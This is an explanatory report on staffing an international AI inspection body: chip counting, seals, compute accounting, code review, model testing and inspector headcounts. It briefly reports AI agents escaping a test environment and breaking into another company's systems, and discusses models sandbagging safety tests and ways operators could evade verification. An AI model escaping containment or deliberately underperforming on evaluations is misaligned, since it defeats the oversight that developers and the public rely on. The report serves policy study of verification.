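# Staffing and running an international AI inspection organisation

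## What is an international AI inspection organisation, and how close is one to existing?

An international AI inspection organisation would be a body created by agreement among states. Its staff would visit the sites where companies and governments build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to check whether they follow agreed rules. No such organisation exists as of December 2026. Political leaders, scientists and AI companies have proposed something like it since 2023, usually with the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna in mind. These calls became more frequent after July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

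Governments have not yet agreed on the rules that such a body would check, and the inspectors' work would depend on which rules they choose. Possible rules include limits on how fast companies may develop new models, compulsory safety tests before release, and standards for keeping a model contained while its developer tests it.

### How the parts fit together

Verification is the process of checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule. It draws on remote sensors, satellite images, trade records, the party's own declarations, and inspections, in which the organisation's staff visit to check facts in person.

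Suppose a treaty requires its members to declare every large AI data centre, a site holding many specialised chips for training or running AI models. One member declares a site with 20,000 chips and states that the operator uses them only to run finished models for customers. Analysts at the inspection organisation's headquarters compare the declaration with satellite images and notice that the cooling plant looks too big for 20,000 chips. Two inspectors fly out, count the racks, compare serial numbers with the declared list, and find 26,000 chips. They report this to the head of the organisation, who asks the government to explain. Perhaps more chips arrived after the government filed its declaration, and a corrected declaration settles the matter. If the government has no good answer, the report goes to the governing board, the group of member states that sets policy and approves budgets.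 The board decides whether the state broke the treaty and what should follow.

The analysts, the inspectors and their chief all belong to the secretariat, the permanent staff of the organisation. Their job is to establish facts. Board members are usually diplomats with instructions from their capitals, and the verdict is theirs. An inspector who has counted 6,000 undeclared chips cannot fine anyone or switch anything off. (Counting is also the easy part of the example. Showing that nobody trained a new model on those chips is a good deal harder.)

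### Two inspectorates that already work

States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and guard against its military use. The agency's system for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons is called safeguards. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that under the standard agreement the agency must verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is harder to verify because it means looking for things that nobody declared. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The figure of 190 slightly overstates the coverage, because some states with very little nuclear material still hold an old form of agreement that, by the IAEA's own account,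 suspends the agency's right to verify there.

The IAEA's Statute sets out what happens after a breach, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the procedure into steps. Inspectors report to the Director General through the deputy in charge of safeguards, the Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, and the Board makes a formal finding. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can cut off the agency's own technical assistance, but stronger sanctions have to come from the Security Council or individual governments. By 2022 the IAEA had dealt with six cases of non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The procedure does not by itself secure access for inspectors. In March 2026 the Director General told the Board that Iran was still letting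 inspectors into facilities untouched by the attacks of June 2025, but had otherwise provided neither the reports nor the access that its agreement requires (IAEA, 2026).

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" tend to overlook that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open selected civilian sites to inspection. An AI inspectorate built the same way could end up inspecting every country except the United States and China, where most developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) are based.

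On this point the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the better precedent. It has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the ban applies equally to all 193 members. Its inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their stockpiles, and in July 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which was American. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants that make or use substances on the Convention's lists, so they are used to working inside private companies that have trade secrets. When they find a breach, the 41 states on the Executive Council can demand that the offender remedy it. The full membership can suspend a state's rights and, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights after OPCW investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin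 and chlorine.

### What the proposals ask for

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority able to "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. Projects below that level would not need licences or audits. The founders suggested that companies begin voluntarily, individual countries follow, and the international agency come last.

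A few weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He endorsed the model in general terms and did not discuss inspectors. He also named the main obstacle, according to TRT World: "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations."

For the next two years, the calls were less specific about institutions. In a letter covered by Fortune (2024), scientists asked each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents, and left a new international body for the long term. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. "Verifiable" implies that someone would check compliance, but the signatories demanded no concrete next steps, as Jackson (2025) noted in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding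 Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*. Governments have no such agreement less than a month before that deadline.

The subject came up again in the summer of 2026, when staff of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, counted more than 1,300 signatories. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explained that no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on, so each would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to the deal. The staff asked for the means of verification, but not for an organisation to carry it out.

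National leaders took up the idea of an international institution on 21 September 2026, when the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement with 22 signatories. These included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China. The statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says companies should submit to compulsory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

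The statement does not mention inspectors. "Enable verification" could mean a corps of international inspectors, an office that accredits private evaluators, or one that only circulates national findings. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred an IAEA-like structure within the UN, but that the form should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea merely for its link to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the statement is not binding, does not establish an agency, and does not specify the thresholds.

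Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went somewhat further and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, as the example for technical rules and to the IAEA as the example for verification, which comes close to asking for inspectors. The suggested starting point is more modest, with scientists cooperating on comparable tests and incident reports shared across borders. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that a convention would still leave open whether an international body should have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

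On 13 October 2026, roughly 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for a narrower body. It would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories also wanted new models to start out cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight. News reports of the letter mention no international inspectors. Without someone to look for unreported failures, the registry would hold only what companies chose to submit. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" with a wider remit, covering the testing, evaluation and release of models as well as incident reports, according to BetaKit's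 *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

In the most recent proposal, on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people stay in control of AI and can step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", and the technology serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham did not propose an international inspectorate or say who would employ the independent experts. G20 leaders are due to consider the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

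Over three and a half years, the idea has gained much more influential backers, but its wording has become softer. Three of OpenAI's founders used the word "inspect" in 2023, but none of the 2026 government texts contains it.

Some critics think the effort is misdirected. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he would rather see Europe and the United States enforce their existing laws by threatening prison terms or fines in the billions. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The point about delay is hard to dispute. But a pact to limit AI between rivals such as the United States and China would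 require each side to have information it believes about the other's data centres, and European or American courts cannot provide that.

### What exists now

Several governments have technical staff who test frontier models. Britain opened the first institute of this kind in November 2023 to examine new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is still the best known. The companies agreed to testing in a non-binding statement. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, conceded at the time that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*.

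Such access can easily lapse, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the British institute. According to Reuters, the US government also blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access until 11 October. The institute's American counterpart, which also tests by agreement with the companies, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

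The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and to evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which the Office is part of, can also fine those companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies' duties under the Act apply to models placed on the European market. Biometric Update observes that the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 all happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. It is less clear how far the Office's powers extend to models that developers have not yet released.

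The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first global assessment in the summer of 2026. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to inspect anything. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, complained that summer that no multilateral body had technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work. He proposed a small UN evaluation unit, built from the organisation's existing computing services, and wanted companies to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. Accascina also recalled that an atomic agency looked politically impossible in 1953, when nuclear capability was concentrated in two hostile powers, yet existed four years later. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the agency of 1957 had no right to inspect either power's weapons programmes. The proposed unit could start soon, but it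 would depend on the same company consent that the British institute found so fragile.

If governments agree on a treaty, they will still have to recruit specialists in chips, model testing and computer security, whom AI companies also want to hire. They will have to manage conflicts of interest among member states, which will vote on budgets and breaches while having their own companies to protect and rivals to expose. They will also have to secure access for inspectors. Even an inspector with the right skills and a clear mandate needs a visa, the host state's acceptance, entry to the company's premises, and permission to closely examine machines that hold commercial and sometimes military secrets.

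## What would inspectors check, and what skills would each check need?

What inspectors check depends on the rules governments choose. Most published proposals concentrate on large-scale computing, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable models, and chips are easier to find than ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into four questions. Did the operator run what it declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the same chips also run something undeclared? Are there more chips somewhere else? A cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, an organisation whose inspectors were excellent at counting chips but couldn't read training code would catch only operators who hide chips.

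Two other works supply most of the practical detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) catalogued many methods and estimated how soon each could be in use. They rated a method "high" if engineers already broadly know how to do it, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They had low confidence in most of the ratings. They also assumed governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the ratings measure technical readiness and leave out political obstacles.

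*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, is a complete draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would jointly lead a halt to work towards AI far more capable than people. Its technical secretariat has separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how operators use them, and controlling research. Teams from member states, above all American and Chinese ones, do much of the inspecting, while the secretariat coordinates the work and collects the results. All three works describe the tasks more fully than they describe the people who would do them, so the professions suggested below are mostly inferred from the tasks.

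### Counting chips against a declared inventory

Under the draft treaty, each state has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Operators need approval to move chips and must give 14 days' notice so that inspectors can watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until the secretariat certifies its destruction, so that operators can't write off good chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

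On site, inspectors can check a random sample of the chips on the list rather than find every one. If the operator has removed 5% of the declared chips, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is gone (the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%). Catching a loss of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 checks. This works only if the operator cannot learn the sample in advance or move chips between racks during the visit. Sampling from the list also finds only missing chips, not surplus ones. To find the 6,000 extra chips in the earlier example, inspectors would have to choose racks at random and check whether each chip in them is on the list.

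Analysts at headquarters then compare the count with manufacturers' sales records, transfer notices and earlier registers. A data-centre technician could do the on-site work, which mainly requires opening servers safely and knowing what is inside. An accountant or auditor could design the sample and reconcile the records, and neither they nor the technician would need to know how a model learns.

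Serial numbers are unreliable because a government could copy them onto other chips. A better test is to send the chip a random number and have the chip digitally sign it with a secret key stored inside. Some chips, including the H100, already hold such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand attack by a well-funded state with physical access to the chip.

They nevertheless rated the basic count as high, and ready within a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gave the opposite rating to the paperwork behind it. She looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and considered how complex the equivalent would be, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. One tool is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of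 all the nuclear material at a facility, which the agency uses to calculate whether any is missing. The AI version would be a confidential list of a data centre's hardware, from chips and memory to cooling systems. Krawec rated it low because no international body has the power to demand it. The two ratings are compatible because counting chips is technically easy but close to impossible without a treaty that authorises it.

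### Checking chips, seals and cameras for tampering

A count is valid only on the day of the visit, so inspectors keep it valid afterwards by sealing equipment and installing cameras that watch the racks and exits. The IAEA already does this on a large scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures cited by Scher and colleagues. At an AI data centre, inspectors would check that each seal is intact and carries the right number, and that no camera has moved or lost power. They would also examine a sample of the sealed enclosures to confirm that nobody has opened them. Reviewers at headquarters would check the footage for gaps and for anyone adding or removing hardware. Technicians can learn both jobs in months. Scher and Thiergart thought joint monitoring of the entrances and exits could start within two years, but estimated one to five years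 for seals and packaging that reliably show whether someone has interfered with a chip.

Tampering inside the chip requires separate checks. Some proposals rely on security features that would make a chip record its own activity accurately, and someone has to confirm that these features are present and still work. Similar features have often proved vulnerable. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that carried a high certification, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the factory built the chip as designed. In principle, engineers can scan the finished circuit and compare it with the design code, but Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably at scale as an unsolved problem.

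Hardware security engineers would do this work, mostly in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country review the designs and test a few randomly chosen chips from the production line, under strict rules against leaks. The host country would need similar experts, because a foreign sensor attached to a server could be a spying device and the host will want to take a few apart before it lets the rest in.

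### Comparing a building with its declared design

IAEA inspectors also check that a nuclear plant matches the drawings its operator filed, because an extra pipe may mean an undeclared process. In a data centre, the equivalent clues are power lines, cooling pipes and network cables. An inspector would walk through the building with the drawings, trace the electricity supply from the substation to the racks, and look for rooms or connections not shown on them.

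Inspectors could roughly estimate the number of chips at a site from its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is 1.3 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server. A site with 20,000 chips should then draw about 26 megawatts, and one with 26,000 about 34. An accountant at headquarters could spot the difference in the electricity bills. The method works less well where a building mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty asks states to keep AI chips apart from other hardware where they can.

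The cables between chips may be the most useful thing to inspect. Training a large model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. Small groups of chips can run a finished model for customers (inference) while sending little more than text to the outside. A treaty could therefore require operators to divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the network equipment against the approved plan, and cameras would watch for changes. A network engineer could do this check without seeing any of the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart rated the method high and thought it could be in place within a year. However, limits tight enough to block training might also prevent a legitimate service from handling images or video, and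 researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

Inspectors would also need to visit chip factories. Fewer than 20 plants made cutting-edge AI chips in 2024. Inspectors would check that a plant's capacity matches what its owner declares and that every chip leaving it is added to the register. Auditors can track the stock, but judging how many chips a production line could make takes someone who has worked in semiconductor manufacturing.

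### Looking for undeclared sites

Most of this search happens at headquarters. Satellite-image analysts look for new substations, rows of cooling equipment, and buildings that stay warm day and night. Other analysts follow chip shipments, company accounts and electricity use. When the evidence points to a particular building, inspectors make a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The draft treaty gives the host 24 hours to let them in and allows at most 20 such visits a year per country. The inspectors' job inside is fairly simple, because racks and industrial cooling are hard to mistake for anything else. Scher and colleagues imagine teams visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a secret data centre, since smelters use comparable amounts of power.

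Smaller hidden clusters are harder to find, and theEntry threshold a treaty sets determines whether the search mainly needs image analysts or investigators. Scher and colleagues judge satellite images very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, only somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100. Their treaty would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which is just over two standard servers. At that size the organisation would depend on informants, sales records and police work against smugglers. The records are incomplete, as Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is easier.

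Scher and Thiergart would put less effort into searching for data centres and more into tracking each chip from the factory onwards. An image analyst cannot easily tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and an operator can spread a large project over several small sites. But tracking new chips would not locate the millions already sold, so the organisation would need both image analysts and analysts who track chips.

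Inspectors could copy the way the IAEA monitors public information. The agency's database, the Open Source Information System, searches the web twice a day for nuclear keywords and collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, then confirm or discard the items and correct the tags. According to Krawec, this takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day, and the collected material feeds into the agency's annual review of each state.

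Krawec rated an AI version of the database high, because independent researchers could build one now without permission from any government or company. It would collect records of model releases, patents and chip shipments, among other things. The work would need the skills of a good librarian or journalist, along with languages and some knowledge of the industry. The database would help analysts decide where to look, and staff could start learning the work before any treaty exists. It would contain little about a state project that nobody has discussed in public.

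### Checking what computation was run

Even if the count is right, the seals are intact and the building matches its plans, the operator may have used the declared chips to train a forbidden model. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector cannot tell which is happening by looking at the racks.

The direct solution is to read the code, and the draft treaty relies heavily on this. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need permission. Sixteen H100s would reach the lower figure in about a week and the upper one in two years. Before a run in this range, the operator must disclose the code, the data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then check that the code uses only techniques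 from an approved list and approve the run in writing. They may not take any data away.

The person who signs that approval must recognise a new training method in a company's code, where the developer may have disguised it, while the company waits impatiently. This is the hardest job in the treaty to fill, because only a machine-learning researcher with recent experience of large training runs is likely to manage it. This check needs no new technology, but it exposes the company's most valuable secrets to representatives of a rival power.

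Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use such people less often. An expert inspector reads the code once and confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, less specialised staff compare new readings with that record and call the expert back only if the pattern changes or the operator replaces the software. They thought this could be ready within two years. The initial code reading is essential because, without it, a state could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, a loss that a determined government would accept.

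A third approach is to repeat part of the training. The operator keeps a detailed log of each training run, including copies of the model saved at various stages. Inspectors choose a few segments at random, rerun them on separate machines and see whether the results match. Those machines would handle the operator's secrets, so both sides have to trust them. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers while the host controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, if necessary with metal shielding to block radio signals. Several technical problems remain, including how to detect a log fabricated to pass the test. Scher and Thiergart estimated that preparing the method would take one to five years and preparing a trusted site up to six.

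Analysts combine the results of all these checks in a method called compute accounting. They add up the work they have verified and subtract it from the total that the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator passes. But honest operators repeat some calculations to save memory, so their chips may do more work than they declare. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company declares a run of 10^25 operations but its chips actually perform 1.5 × 10^25. The gap may be innocent, but it is five times the largest run that the draft treaty permits. Judging it takes someone who knows how efficient a given training run ought to be, and Baker and colleagues count that estimate among the open research problems.

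Chips or attached devices that report on their own activity might one day do much of this work. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure versions in the previous year, and expected them to take another two to five years. Under their treaty, if the secretariat cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, which any technician can check.

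### Examining a developer's models, records and staff

Some rules concern the model itself, for example a requirement that it pass certain safety tests before release. Inspectors first have to establish that the company is testing the same model it sells. They can do this with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's internal numbers, which changes if anyone alters even one number. If the tested and released models have the same hash, they are identical. Specialised hardware can also run a test without showing the questions to the company or the model to the inspectors. The UK AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues suspect that a skilled attacker could break current versions of the hardware.

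Until the hardware improves, an inspector can sit beside the company's researchers while they run the tests, and colleagues at headquarters can repeat some of them on the public version of the model. It takes a machine-learning researcher to notice that a test is badly set up, or that a model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything a model can do. Inspectors also can't solve the problem of a model that genuinely scores below the agreed limit on a test that fails to measure the danger.

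Paper records are easier to check. Accountants can compare chip purchases, electricity bills, cloud contracts and payrolls with the projects a company has declared. If a payroll showed a team of 80 engineers with no declared project, inspectors would have reason to ask what the team was working on. Companies could also volunteer information, as states do under the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which lets them send the agency extra trade data or report more often than required. Krawec gave an AI equivalent of the scheme a medium rating. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of computing use, incident reports and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. But each company would decide what to reveal, so inspectors could use the information to cross-check other evidence but could not rely on it alone.

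The last source is the staff. The draft treaty provides for interviews with people who have worked on restricted research or something close to it, and places auditors permanently inside some high-risk organisations. The numbers look manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. The obvious arrangement is to pair a professional interviewer, who knows how to put a nervous engineer at ease and return to an evasive answer, with a machine-learning researcher, who can tell when an answer makes no technical sense.

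Scher and Thiergart rated both interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers high and ready within a year. Neither requires new technology. It is uncertain how much they would reveal because, as Baker and colleagues point out, that depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral conditions, with guarantees of safety for interviewees, whereas the draft treaty allows the researcher's own government to supervise the conversation. The drafters intend this to protect against misconduct by the interviewers, but an engineer who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official from that state.

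### Which tasks need scarce experts?

The table sorts the tasks by the skills they need. "Months" applies to recruits who already have a related trade, such as server maintenance, auditing or image analysis. It is a judgement, since nobody has yet trained an AI inspector for a treaty. The time estimates date from 2024 and 2025.

| Staffing need | Task | Who could do it | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
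| Skills that can be taught in months | Count chips and reconcile the register | Data-centre technician, accountant | Usable now; copied serial numbers are a weakness |
| | Check seals and cameras | Technician, footage reviewer | Cameras usable now; reliable chip seals 1–5 years |
| | Compare buildings, power use and cables with plans | Electrical or network engineer, accountant | Usable now; better training methods may defeat cable limits |
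| | Search for undeclared sites | Satellite-image, trade and open-source analysts | Good for very large sites, poor below about 1,000 chips |
| Scarce frontier-AI expertise | Read code and approve training runs | Machine-learning researcher | Usable now, if the operator reveals its code |
| | Observe and repeat model tests | Machine-learning researcher | Usable now, but a test may miss hidden abilities |
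| | Question technical staff | Interviewer paired with a machine-learning researcher | Usable now; reliability unknown |
| No agreed method yet | Prove that a chip's security features are genuine and intact | Hardware security engineer | Open research problem |
| | Verify past computation without exposing the code | Machine-learning researcher, hardware security engineer | Roughly 1–6 years |
| | Prove that a model is not hiding abilities | Machine-learning researcher | May be impossible for advanced models |

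The mix of staff therefore depends on the treaty's terms. If governments agreed only to declare their chips and keep them where they are, technicians, auditors and image analysts could do nearly all the work, supported by a small laboratory of hardware specialists. A limit on training would also require machine-learning researchers, though cable limits could reduce the number needed at sites that only run finished models. If every medium-sized training run needed written approval, as in the draft treaty, two such researchers, one American and one Chinese, would be needed at each site where a developer wants to start a run.

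## How many inspectors would be needed?

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many sites a treaty covers, how often inspectors visit each one, and how long a visit takes. No AI inspectorate has records to plan from, so the IAEA is the natural starting point.

### What the IAEA does with its staff

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on about 3,000 field activities at about 1,300 sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. By 2025 the number of activities had hardly changed, but they covered more than 1,400 sites, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

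On the 2023 figures, an average site receives 2.3 visits a year. Each visit takes a little under five inspector-days on average, so a site uses about 11 inspector-days annually. The effort varies widely, and a full stocktake at a large plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Between visits, the agency relies on its cameras and seals.

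Published counts of IAEA inspectors range from about 250 to about 800. *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the IAEA's magazine, gives the agency's most recent detailed figures. Around 870 people work in the Department of Safeguards, and about 275 of them are inspectors whom the agency regularly sends into the field. Counts near 800 therefore probably describe the whole department, and the count of 250 could be the same group of inspectors in another year. *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* (Borchers) does not define the 350 in its title, which may include managers and technicians who are qualified to inspect but seldom travel. The useful number for planning is 275, because those inspectors work the 14,000 days.

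That works out at only about 50 days per inspector per year. The 2021 figure was similar, at 52, although inspectors also spent 2,136 days in quarantine because of the pandemic. Yet in a 2024 vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*, the IAEA tells applicants to expect around 100 days of duty travel. Part of the difference is probably that duty travel includes flights, courses and meetings, while the 14,000 days were all spent at the sites. Senior inspectors may also travel less than new ones. For the rest of the year, inspectors plan visits, write up results, review camera footage and help evaluate whole countries.

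### From visits to a headcount

The basic calculation is simple:

inspectors = (sites × visits per site per year × team size × days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector per year

A field day is one day that one inspector spends away from base on inspection work. Suppose a treaty covered 200 AI data centres, and a team of four inspectors visited each one four times a year for five days. The visits would take 200 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 16,000 field days a year. If each inspector did 100 field days a year, the organisation would need 160 inspectors.

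The IAEA's figures suggest that 160 is too low. Dividing the agency's 14,000 field days by the job advertisement's 100 days per inspector gives 140 inspectors, about half the number it actually has. If AI inspectors managed 50 field days each, as nuclear inspectors do, the invented treaty would need 320 inspectors rather than 160.

The example also assumes 80 field days per site, far more than the IAEA's average of 11 for nuclear inspections. At the IAEA's average, 200 data centres would take 2,200 field days, which would require 44 inspectors. Eleven days per site might be enough to count chips and check seals, but a team that also has to examine network equipment, training logs and code would need longer.

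Quarterly visits may still be too infrequent. The IAEA bases its timetable partly on how quickly a state could turn a given material into a weapon, so it aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months and of natural uranium within a year. The AI equivalent is the length of a forbidden training run. According to Baker, Google trained PaLM, a large language model released in 2022, on about 6,000 chips in two months. A run of that length could start and finish between two quarterly visits. Monthly visits would triple the work to 48,000 field days and the staff to 960. The cheaper solution is to use cameras, seals and tamper-proof logs to preserve the evidence until the next visit, provided the logs can be trusted.

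### What a permanent presence costs

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them. That 1,700 is 2,080 hours at 40 a week, less 240 for the six weeks' leave that the IAEA offers and roughly 140 for public holidays, sickness and training. Staffing one such post at each of 200 sites would take about 1,000 people, or 2,000 if nobody may work alone.

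These people would have to live near the site. One post has three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. If visiting inspectors each spent 50 days a year in the field, it would take 22 of them to cover one post.

Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because they think reliable checks on chip use probably require it. They expect fewer inspections once chips have secure monitoring features. Inspectors could have continuing access without being on site around the clock. Staffing a post for 40 hours a week takes about 1.2 people, so one post at each of 200 sites would require about 245. Cameras would cover the nights, as they do in nuclear plants. If the IAEA replaced each of its 1,400 cameras with a person on permanent watch, it would need about 7,000 guards.

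### How the size threshold changes the number of sites

Nuclear inspectors do most of their work in a minority of countries. By June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a simplified protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An AI treaty could similarly exempt small data centres, but the reduction in inspectors would depend heavily on the size threshold.

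A ranking of high-performance data centres cited by Baker gives some idea of how many more sites a lower size threshold would cover. The centre in 500th place has 14% of the computing performance of the one in 50th place, so lowering the threshold to a seventh would cover ten times as many sites. If AI data centres followed the same pattern, and 200 of them had more than 10,000 H100s, around 3,000 would have more than 1,000. Inspecting all of those in the same way as the original 200 would take 240,000 field days and 4,800 inspectors. But smaller sites should be quicker to inspect. If two people could finish each inspection in a day, the total would fall to 24,000 field days and 480 inspectors.

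At the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, the same pattern implies hundreds of thousands of sites. The pattern may not hold over such a range, but inspectors could not visit even a tenth of that many. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by prohibiting groups of chips above the threshold outside monitored facilities and moving existing ones into those facilities, so the number of sites to visit depends on how many facilities governments authorise. Baker likewise suggests a large but limited number of authorisations if demand for data centres grows too quickly. Either measure makes the inspectors' job manageable by shifting much of the work to the owners of small clusters, who would have to move their hardware, and to the national police, who would look for owners who did not.

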